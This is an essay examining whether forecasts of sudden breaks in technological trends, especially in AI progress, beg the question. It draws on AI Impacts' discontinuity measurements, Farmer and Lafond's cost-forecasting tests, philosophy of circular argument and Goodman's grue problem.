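# Expecting discontinuous technological change: is the reasoning circular?

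## Technological trends and what counts as a break in one

Technological forecasting means estimating how well a technology will perform, or what it will cost, at a later date. Its simplest method is extrapolation, which means finding the pattern in a measure's past values and extending it. Some forecasters think this method will fail for certain technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), because progress will abruptly depart from its past pattern. Critics reply that this reasoning is circular, because these forecasters assume the break they claim to predict. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what a break is, and people use the word in several senses.

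A trend consists of a measure, a record of its past values and a rule for extending that record. For solar panels, the measure is the price of a module per watt of capacity. The record runs from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* The rule is a constant percentage fall, about 10% a year since 1980. In symbols, p(t) = p₀·e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, has the same form. Farmer and Lafond fitted this rule to cost records for 53 technologies. Not all trends show improvement. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over the last 150 years with no long-term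 direction, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive.

Real records are noisy, so the rule must also specify where the extension starts. One option is to fit a line to all the points and extend it. Farmer and Lafond prefer to start from the latest value. If y is the logarithm of cost, their model is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ, where n is a random shock, and the forecast for τ years ahead is the current y plus μ times τ. Shocks accumulate in this model, so forecast errors grow with distance even when the forecaster knows μ exactly. After a sudden jump, a forecaster using the model starts again from the new level instead of expecting values to return to the old line.

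### Jumps, regime changes and fast smooth growth

Econometricians have long distinguished two ways a trend can shift. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, allowed for a one-time change in either the level of a trend or its slope. A change in level moves the trend line up or down without altering its slope, while a change in slope alters how fast the trend rises or falls from then on.

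The general version of this idea splits a record into periods, or regimes, each with its own coefficients. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write it as yₜ = xₜβ + zₜδⱼ + uₜ. The coefficients β apply to the whole record, δⱼ apply only in regime j, and u is noise. A record with m break dates has m + 1 regimes, and the standard way to find the dates is to try the possible divisions and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. If z includes time, δⱼ includes the slope, so a new regime can have a new growth rate.

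A discontinuity, or break, is progress far above what extrapolation predicted. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates the trend, such as a new growth rate. Econometricians call both structural breaks, but writers on AI mostly use "break" only for the first. The two can occur together or separately. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of technological histories that the research group AI Impacts assembled to inform forecasts of AI, has an example of each case. In 1987 a new compound raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance to a level 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. The record also began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41, so this was both a discontinuity and a regime change. The land speed record had a regime change without a discontinuity. Its growth increased from 1.8 to 164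 miles per hour a year at about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the records as a whole.

Growth can be fast without breaking a trend. Something that doubles every year gains more in its tenth year than in the previous nine combined, but anyone who extended the doubling would have predicted the tenth year correctly. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) explains that *continuous* in this debate means in line with extrapolation, however fast the change, and gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a family of neural networks that generate images. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper in between made small improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project got far ahead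 of the rest.

The usual vocabulary blurs the difference between how fast a change is and how abrupt it is. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Paul Christiano, whose long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky is partly about the shape of takeoff, popularised the phrase "slow takeoff" for a smooth one. The writer Raemon objects to this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. A smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would be speeding up AI research throughout, not only near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". The same distinction applies if AI systems improve their successors in a feedback loop. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches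 people across the board) notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it might look much like one to people living through it.

Telling a smooth curve from a regime change is also hard statistically. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that a standard test for a break will, given enough data, reject "no break" and return a break date even when a series accelerates continuously. The rejection is good evidence that the rate was not constant, but no evidence that it changed abruptly on that date or any other. The paper is about global warming, but the same problem arises with a plot of computer speeds that appears to have a kink. Vera-Valdés instead tests for curvature directly, by adding a curved term such as t² or t·log(t) to the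 straight line and checking whether its coefficient is positive. For temperatures from 1970 to 2025, it was positive in all five major datasets after allowing for El Niño and the solar cycle. This shows, without relying on a break date, that warming has sped up.

### Measuring a break in years

A jump of 500 metres cannot be compared directly with a jump of 90 kelvin, so AI Impacts converts each jump into years. It measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier the progress came than the past trend predicted. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 years or more is large.

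The calculation, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is short:

size of break = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five years, so the break is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation is the same but uses the logarithms of the values.

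The formula subtracts the elapsed years, so it gives zero if a measure stands still for a century and then jumps to exactly where the old trend would have put it. The method also needs at least two earlier points to calculate a rate. After a single jump, the group does not immediately assume that progress will be faster from then on, but after two in a row it starts a new trend.

Bridge spans show how a break in a trend can be measured. The Menai Suspension Bridge opened in Wales in 1826 with a main span, the distance between its towers, of 176 metres. By 1929 the longest suspension span was the 564 metres of the Ambassador Bridge, between the United States and Canada. The record had grown by 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.8 metres a year. Two years later the George Washington Bridge opened in New York with a span of 1,067 metres, "virtually double" that of its largest predecessor, according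 to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* page. The extra 503 metres equal about 133.5 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the two years that had passed gives a break of about 132 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*. On the old trend, a span of that length would have arrived in the early 2060s.

Two later record-holders show how much the answer depends on the rate before the jump. The break sizes come from AI Impacts, and the rates are calculated from the spans.

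| Bridge | Opened | Previous record (metres) | New span (metres) | Average gain per year since 1826 (metres) | Break (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1931 | 564 | 1,067 | 3.8 | 132 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 1,067 | 1,280 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Akashi Kaikyo | 1998 | 1,410 | 1,991 | 8.0 | 56 |

The Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan added more metres than the George Washington Bridge did, but its break is less than half the size. This is because seventeen years had passed since the previous record and the average rate had doubled, in good part because it now included the George Washington Bridge. The 1931 jump seems mostly not to have been a regime change as well. Between the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937 and the Humber Bridge in 1981, the longest span grew by about 3 metres a year, slightly less than before the jump.

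### What the size depends on

The 132-year figure assumes that bridge spans grew along a straight line. If we assume instead that they grew by a steady percentage, which works out at about 1.1% a year from 1826 to 1929, the same bridge is only about 54 years early, making it a moderate break rather than a large one. AI Impacts acknowledges that the history of bridge spans is close to neither a line nor an exponential, and that the size of the breaks, and even which bridges count, depend on which trend is chosen. The George Washington Bridge was one of five that remained breaks under every straight line the group tried.

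Ships are a more extreme case. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. The estimate uses Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for ships in general. But the warship record fits a hyperbola fairly well, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before and which approaches infinity at a definite date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early, depending on how one measures size. The warships had shown seventeen moderate breaks across two measures, but they show none against the hyperbola.

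With hindsight, someone free to choose any curve can fit one through almost any jump and conclude that there was no break. The size of a break is meaningful only if a forecaster could reasonably have chosen the curve from the data before the jump. AI Impacts therefore re-estimates the trend at each point from the data up to then, and assumes a line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow another pattern. It also asks a researcher to judge whether each break was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and calls those that pass *robust*, since a new point that misses the trend is not very surprising when the earlier points are few or scattered.

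The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of curve. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. They did not clearly improve the energy released per dollar, though AI Impacts calls the evidence on cost weak. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of trend as the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead when compared with the structures still standing in 1889. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of a short message some 2,000 years ahead of trend, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship was still quicker for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

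An invention can be called a discontinuity only relative to a particular measure, and anyone can produce a break by choosing a trivial enough one. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery to one street, which rose sharply when a household there discovered the shop's low prices. The group excluded such measures and looked for ones that people had some reason to care about.

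AI Impacts also set aside the first value above zero, treating it as a separate phenomenon. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. The earlier rate of progress was zero, and the formula divides by it, so the break is infinitely large. AI Impacts points out that every measure that begins at zero has one of these breaks, so counting them would show only how many new things there have been. A broader measure often avoids the problem. "Yield of the largest atomic bomb" has no history before 1945, but "energy per unit weight of explosive" has about a thousand years of it, so the jump in that measure has a finite and meaningful size.

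Forecasters who extrapolate a trend to the point where AI systems become very capable get a date, and so a period in which to prepare. A break of twenty years on this measure shortens that period by twenty years. AI Impacts adds that advanced AI would be more likely to cause large shifts of power and to be dangerous if it arrived through a large discontinuity. In that case, it says, research should focus more on how to prepare or get warning, and less on when present trends reach human level. The choice of safety methods also depends on whether progress is discontinuous. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that if each system is only slightly better than the last, developers can deal with many faults as they appear and use existing systems to watch the new ones. If one system is suddenly far more capable than everything before it, they may have to get its goals right the first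 time.

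## The objection that predicting a break assumes its conclusion

The charge of circularity often comes as a passing remark. An unsigned blog post, *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast*, nearly states it outright. The post is about AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The blogger asks why anyone should expect AI systems to match the best human researchers, and finds in the scenario only the idea that a company could deliberately train its models for this, using its own code as data. The argument "more or less takes this achievement for granted", and the rest of the story depends on it.

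The objection can also take a general form. The version below is a reconstruction, and it covers regime changes as well as sudden jumps.

1. The only evidence about a technology's future pace is its past pace.
2. The past pace followed a trend.
3. So anyone who forecasts a break must add a premise, namely that the future will differ from the past.
4. That premise is the conclusion restated.

If this is right, every forecast of a break is circular, because only someone who already expects the break would have reason to accept the added premise.

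The claim that the past pace followed a trend is the least troublesome. Some technologies did not follow one, but a break is a departure from a trend, so people who forecast breaks have to accept the claim too.

The forecaster does have to add a premise, because a trend and its rule yield only the extrapolated value. But that premise need not be "the future will differ from the past." In 1929, for example, workers in New York were already building the George Washington Bridge, and anyone who added the premise that they would probably finish it could forecast a break of more than a century. That premise is about a construction site, and someone could accept it without having heard of the trend.

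The objection depends on its opening claim that past pace is the only evidence. If that were true, nothing could support the added premise that the pace will change, so the forecaster would have to assume it, and the premise would only restate the conclusion. But the forecaster can argue for the premise from designs, budgets and physical limits if these also count as evidence.

Few people would accept that claim if it were stated outright. A milder version, that the past pace is usually the best evidence, is much more plausible, but it supports a different objection, that predicting a break requires good evidence. It doesn't imply that such evidence is impossible. The strict version also creates a problem for people who extrapolate, because a record of the past does not by itself show that the future will resemble it, as David Hume pointed out about all reasoning from experience.

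### Valid arguments and circular ones

Every valid argument has premises that entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A forecast is therefore not circular merely because its premises entail a break. A critic who traces the predicted break back to the premises has shown only that the forecaster reasoned correctly from them. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, takes it for granted that an argument does not beg the question (the traditional name for arguing in a circle) just because it is valid. Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument circular.

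According to Ritola, John Biro considers only the propositions and holds that an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises independently of the conclusion. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, developing an idea of David Sanford's, considers the arguer. He holds that an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on the arguer's reason for believing the conclusion.

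The two accounts can classify the same argument differently. Consider the argument "Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor." Suppose I decided that Jones was a bachelor because he looked like one, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot how I had reached that belief. If I then offer his never having married as proof that he is a bachelor, my reasoning is circular. The same argument would be good if I had learned from the municipal register that he had never married.

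Ritola concludes that we need both accounts, and forecasting gives some reason to agree. A forecaster who draws a steep curve because of a hunch that AI progress will explode, and then cites the curve as evidence for the hunch, makes the mistake Sinnott-Armstrong describes. Another forecaster might derive the same curve from data. Readers of a published forecast can seldom tell how the forecaster arrived at the curve, so it is usually more practical to ask, as Biro does, whether anyone could have reason to believe the premise without first believing the conclusion.

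Work on how justification passes from premises to conclusions makes this more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) presents two examples from the philosopher Crispin Wright. In one, a man ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago. This is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose, and that premise passes its support on to the conclusion that he will shortly die. The conclusion is a kind of forecast of a break, because the man has woken up every morning of his life and extrapolation would predict that he will wake up tomorrow.

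Wright's other example involves identical twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. Someone sees a girl who looks just like Jessica and infers that she is Jessica, and therefore that she is not Jocelyn. The reasoning is valid, but the girl's looks support "she is Jessica" only for someone who already has reason to think she is not Jocelyn, so the argument cannot provide that reason. More generally, Wright holds that evidence often supports a claim only given some background information, and an argument that relies on that information cannot also support it. A passport in Jessica's name would support the same premise even for someone with no prior view about Jocelyn, and the argument would then work.

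Forecasters can easily assume what they are trying to prove. Suppose the last few points on a graph of AI performance rise faster than the earlier ones. A forecaster infers that a new, faster regime has begun, and from this concludes that the recent rise is not a temporary bump. But a bump and a new regime look alike in their first few points, so the forecaster can infer a new regime from them only with a separate reason to rule out a bump, such as knowledge that developers have permanently changed their training method.

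### A test, and two arguments to try it on

These examples suggest a test for any forecast of a break: could someone who doubts the break still have reason to accept the premise?

The test concerns reasons, not whether a particular doubter is persuaded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* says an argument can resolve doubt when it can justify its conclusion even for someone who initially disbelieved it or withheld judgement. Wright and the philosopher Martin Davies once closely tied an argument's ability to pass on justification to this power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers now separate the two, because an argument's power to resolve doubt varies with its audience. The charge of circularity also depends partly on the audience. The article *Begging the Question* observes that we usually make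 the charge with a particular sort of listener in mind. But a listener who rejects every premise on seeing where it leads has not shown that the argument is circular.

The test also has to cover the forecaster's unstated premises. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, counts a set of premises as circular if the conclusion is one of the premises the reasoner would have to accept, directly or indirectly, to accept the conclusion.

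A famous argument for a break has an unstated premise of this kind. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why a doubter need not agree. Designing machines might be like chess, in the sense that exponential improvements in what goes in produce only linear improvements in what comes out. If I is a machine's intelligence, the post's assumption is

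dI/dt = c·log I

and intelligence at time T then grows roughly like T·log T, barely faster than a straight line. Squaring a machine's intelligence would only double the rate at which it improved. A person can therefore grant that machines will design better machines and still see no explosion coming. To get one, Good needs the further premise that each improvement speeds up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

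Suppose a forecaster claims that improvements will come fast enough to cause a break and, when asked why, answers that self-improving machines would set off an intelligence explosion. This argument is circular because it gives a reason to believe the claim only to people who already expect the explosion.

Good's own sentence leaves its premise unsupported, but it is not circular in this way. An unsupported premise is a more common fault and easier to fix. Ritola treats begging the question as a special case of using an unwarranted premise, and it is easy to mistake the general fault for the special one. The blogger's complaint about AI 2027 concerns the general fault. If the scenario made a thin case that AI systems can do the work of top researchers, it lacked evidence. We can get that evidence by giving AI systems the work, whatever we expect to happen afterwards.

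A second forecaster might defend the same premise with measurements. Records of past AI research show roughly how much progress sped up when more effort went into it, and surveys and experiments show how much of the research AI systems now do. If both figures are high enough, improvements in AI will outpace the growing difficulty of making more of them, and progress will rise above its old trend. This argument is not circular, because a doubter can inspect the measurements, and they might have come out too low. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the premise without assuming the conclusion. It concludes that the feedback loop might produce an explosion under certain conditions, but that growth that heads for infinity at a definite date is harder to get than recent economic models implied. It also describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches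 infinity.

An argument that passes the test can still be unsound, because the measurements may be poor or because what holds for today's research may not hold for machines much more capable than any we have. The second forecaster has to assume that the measured relationship will persist, which is itself an extrapolation. A critic who objects to breaks because they depart from extrapolation can dispute the details of this assumption but can hardly object in principle to extrapolating.

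### Four different complaints

Critics who say that a forecast assumes its conclusion may mean any of four faults, which need different fixes.

An argument is most plainly circular when a premise restates the conclusion. "AI is a revolutionary technology, so it will not follow the old trend" is circular if "revolutionary" just means not following old trends. More data cannot fix this, so the forecaster needs another premise.

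Another complaint is that a model's curve already assumes the break. A hyperbola such as x = c/(T − t) goes to infinity at date T for any positive c, so fitting it to data can determine only when the break comes, not whether it comes. Critics have said something similar about a curve in the AI 2027 forecasting model. But the choice of curve is a premise like any other, and there may be independent grounds for it. Readers can check whether the forecaster had reason to prefer this curve to others that fit about as well, and whether the break disappears under those.

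People who expect progress to level off face the same objection. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) write that a model "assumes what it tries to explain", referring to S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. An S-curve always has a ceiling, so anyone who fits one will find a ceiling. Their example is Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted many S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected adoption to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. They think assuming a ceiling is reasonable for something like a share of the population, which cannot exceed 100%, but much less reasonable for the whole history of technology.

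Another objection is that someone picked the comparison cases to produce the break. A list of nuclear weapons, the 1987 superconductors and the George Washington Bridge makes breaks look normal. This is a sampling problem rather than circular reasoning, because every case on the list is real and a doubter can accept them all. The solution is to decide which cases belong in the class before looking at how they turned out, but people disagree a good deal about which ones those are when the subject is AI.

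Samples of experts can go wrong in the same way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that people who answer such surveys probably already take the idea seriously. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters ran, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. Fisher and Severini suspect the surveys partly measured the views of a movement whose arguments Bostrom had meant to set aside.

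The last complaint is that the forecast fits any outcome. "A break will come eventually" is compatible with a thousand years of steady progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns partly has this problem. As Fisher and Severini describe it, each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but new technologies take over and the overall pattern stays exponential. A slowdown in any one technology is therefore not evidence against the theory. However, Kurzweil also predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, which he calls the singularity, and that prediction can be checked. A forecast without a date, a measure and a size is much harder to check. This problem is nearly the opposite of circularity, since a circular argument at least has a definite conclusion.

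### Whether anyone can predict an invention

An argument from Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre might still support the claim that past pace is the only evidence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could would know it already. MacIntyre applied this to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, since making the prediction requires having the concept.

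We can apply the two philosophers' argument to trend lines, though neither was discussing them. Breaks often come from inventions. If nobody can describe a future invention, nobody can cite it now as evidence, and the only evidence we have is the record of the past.

The usual reply is that we can predict that something will come without knowing what it will be. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted, without describing the wheel, that people would find a much easier way to move heavy loads. Extrapolating a trend depends on this kind of prediction as much as forecasting a break does. Anyone who expects solar panels to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year is predicting that engineers will keep finding improvements, most of which nobody can yet describe. If the argument ruled out such predictions, it would rule out trend forecasts too.

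Some people accept this consequence. Horner, in *Googling the Future*, calls technological forecasting "conceptually and logically flawed" and recommends profound scepticism about all of it. This position is at least consistent, but it does not support a critic who rejects forecasts of breaks and still expects the trend to continue.

The reply shows only that such predictions are possible. Each still needs evidence, and Fisher and Severini's history includes some discouraging examples. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams could predict this by extending a trend, without knowing what anyone would invent, but 2025 passed without progress taking that shape.

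In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published what Fisher and Severini call the first statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. Vinge was surer of the outcome than of the process, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Ten years later he named three mechanisms: steadily accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition among people who each want to be first. The later argument commits him to more, but it is better because a doubter can ask whether each mechanism exists and how strong it is, which the 1983 statement didn't allow.

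### Who has to prove what

The real difficulty may be how much proof a forecast of a break requires, rather than circularity. Fisher and Severini argue that "transformationalists", people who expect AI to transform society, carry a heavy burden of proof. To justify the belief that human-level AI is on the horizon, transformationalists must show that intelligence is possible without a biological basis and that we could recognise it. They must also give good reasons to think that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and show that technology will keep progressing exponentially. People who call the transformation inevitable must be certain of all this, which Fisher and Severini consider closer to faith than to science. Fisher and Severini allow that the weaker claim, that transformation is likely, is easier to defend.

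Most of this burden is to show that things will go on as before. The transformationalists Fisher and Severini describe, most clearly Kurzweil, mostly reach their conclusion by extending an exponential trend. A transformation is different from a break, and someone who expects AI to leave its trend does not need to show that exponential progress will continue. They need evidence of a change, but the burden Fisher and Severini place on transformationalists does not tell us how much.

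Under their framework, people who extrapolate a trend are also making a claim about causes. Progress accelerates if innovations arrive faster than new bottlenecks appear, stagnates if bottlenecks appear faster, and holds steady if the two stay in balance. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so keeping up the same rate of progress takes ever more effort. The trend may well continue, but anyone who expects it to has to explain where the extra effort will come from.

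Fisher and Severini also worry that belief in a coming transformation helps to bring it about. Governments and companies that think advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first. This loop is causal, since the belief adds to the spending and the spending may speed up progress. Someone who thinks the believers have misjudged the technology can still look up how much they are spending on it, so the spending passes the test as evidence even if the belief behind it is unfounded.

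According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that AI will go from its starting point to many times the intelligence of the cleverest human within years or months at most. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and finds that we do not have enough. More evidence could meet this objection, but not the charge of circularity. Thorstad is also objecting to one very large and very fast change. A forecast that some measure of AI progress will jump twenty years ahead of its trend is a smaller claim, and how extraordinary it is depends partly on how often other technologies have made such jumps.

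## Whether expecting a trend to continue is equally circular

People who forecast that a trend will continue also need the premise that the old rule will keep working. If the past pace of change were the only evidence, they could defend this premise only by citing that pace.

David Hume explained in the eighteenth century why that defence fails. Whenever we use the past to predict the future, we assume that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this assumption, because we can imagine nature changing course without contradicting ourselves. Experience can't prove it either, because anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past since it always has is already relying on that assumption.

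A doubter can accept that extrapolation has often worked and still question whether this shows that it will keep working. The extrapolator can defend that inference only by extrapolating again, from past success to future success. Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular because it uses the rule of inference it defends.

But Hume's argument applies equally to forecasts of a break. A forecaster in 1929 who expected workers to finish the George Washington Bridge was also relying on past experience with steel cables and building crews. The more practical difficulty is that even if the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in what respect.

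### One record, several rules

Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. Both patterns have held without exception, but someone who expects emeralds to keep being green predicts that those first examined after the date will be green, while someone who expects them to keep being grue predicts that they will be blue.

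The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose a measure of some technology stood at 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years.

| Rule for extending the record | Year 4 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last step (add 20 each year) | 60 | 180 |
| Make each step 10 larger than the one before | 70 | 460 |
| Repeat the doubling | 80 | 5,120 |

If the fourth value is 80, someone who expected the last step to repeat sees two years of progress in one, while someone who expected another doubling sees the trend continue. If it is 60, the first person sees the trend continue and the second sees a slowdown. The first three values are slight evidence against repeating the last step, since that rule would have predicted 30 for the third year. They don't distinguish between the other two rules, which both fit all three values.

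Forecasters face this choice with AI. The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. On that curve, growth was steepest on 6 June 2025 and has slowed since.

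Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in raw task length depend mostly on the latest models, whose horizons are longest. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% miss counts the same whether the horizon is a minute or three hours. Which curve looks better therefore depends largely on the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues warn that the two errors are not directly comparable, and say that data alone cannot rule out either future.

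Even the points on METR's chart depend on a choice of rule, because time horizons have to be estimated from which tasks an AI model passed and failed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes an alternative statistical model that predicts those passes and failures better overall than METR's basic method.

### What favours continuation

The usual answer to Goodman is that "green" is simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on one's vocabulary. The word "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to explain what "green" means. Similarly, whether a trend looks straight on a chart depends on the axis. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a curve on an ordinary one, and constant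 yearly gains do the reverse.

Simplicity still counts against some rules, such as "doubling until June 2027 and tripling after that", which contains a date that needs explaining in any notation forecasters actually use. This is a modest reason to expect no sudden change at a date that nobody can explain. Simplicity doesn't help anyone choose between an exponential and an S-curve, because both are fairly simple.

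Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which means preferring the terms that people have used in past predictions. People have made many predictions with "green" and none with "grue". Steady percentage growth is similarly entrenched in technological forecasting. But entrenchment mostly describes a habit, and a forecaster still wants to know whether the habit gives good forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on their cost records. They put themselves in each past year in turn, looked only at the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast the later costs that the record already contained. This gave 6,391 forecasts reaching up to twenty years ahead. If each yearly change is a steady drift plus random noise, the expected squared error at a distance of τ years, measured against the variance of the noise, is

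(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times an ordinary year's fluctuation at one year ahead, 8 times at ten years and 14 times at twenty. The actual errors followed this pattern fairly well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for a tendency of good and bad years to cluster. Some of the records contain clear breaks, and the errors include their effects. The breaks were too small or too rare to make forecasting useless.

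This is good evidence for extrapolation, though two features of the sample make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the records that were available, and they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. But the alternative to extrapolation is often expert opinion, and for several decades experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of what they turned out to be.

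The track record also supports more than one rule. Wright's law holds that cost depends on how many units people have ever made, rather than on the date. Farmer and Lafond report that when Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting rules in 2013, Wright's law and a constant yearly percentage fall roughly tied for first place. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a summary that puts Wright's law slightly ahead. A tie isn't surprising, because the two rules give identical forecasts when cumulative production x grows at a steady rate g. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), it then falls at the steady rate w·g. The forecasts differ only when production stops growing at its old rate, much as "green" and "grue" differ only after the chosen date. To predict solar prices if factories stop expanding, a forecaster has to decide which rule describes the cause.

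### How much weight to give the curve

In an online discussion in 2025 and 2026, forecasters disagreed about how far to trust a rising trend without knowing what drives it. One participant argued that sceptics are often right that a particular source of progress will run out, but wrong that the trend will end as a result. Engineers run out of room to shrink transistors, or companies run short of good training data, and then progress comes from another source. The causes we can list are usually only part of what drives progress, because people with strong incentives keep looking for new ones. That makes it easy to overestimate the obstacles, so the participant gave some weight to the prediction that the trend will continue.

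In reply, one participant agreed that past trends deserve "some weight" but asked how much, and for which kinds of trend extrapolation had worked well. Someone in 2009 who relied heavily on the past trend in Spain's GDP could have badly misjudged the next ten years. Another participant mentioned world population, whose growth rate peaked about sixty years ago. A third pointed out that exponential growth must eventually stop: a thousand people growing in number by 0.9% a year would, after 20,000 years, be about as numerous as the atoms in the observable universe. But the same participant thought it extremely hard to predict when a curve will bend, because an early S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential.

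*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from 2026, collects cases in which forecasters predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and energy forecasters made the same mistake with the growth of solar power. The essay's top example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, because the next model released landed above the curve. These cases show that it is hard to predict when a trend will level off, but they were chosen because the forecasts were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

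The essay says that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. For a process nobody understands, it recommends Lindy's law, the assumption that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T ÷ (T + x) chance of lasting another x years. If the present era of AI began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026 and had a 22% chance of ending within two years.

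This estimate depends on when the trend began. Ge and colleagues think the recent growth came from a separate technology, training models to reason step by step, which they date to September 2024. Under Lindy's law, a trend about two years old has a 50% chance of ending within the next two years. Applying the law therefore requires first answering Goodman's question of which pattern is continuing.

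*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* draws a harsher conclusion from charts of AI revenue. Whether the revenue will level off depends on the technology, and "the answer to that question is not in the chart." Many young companies and industries grow very fast for a few years, and extending their curves far enough would have each of them take over the world economy. We don't expect that, because we know what will stop them. The conclusion goes too far if it means that a record is no evidence at all, since Farmer and Lafond forecast costs tolerably well without knowing what lay behind the trend in any of their technologies. It is more persuasive for long forecasts, where their errors were large, and for young trends, where their method had little data to work with.

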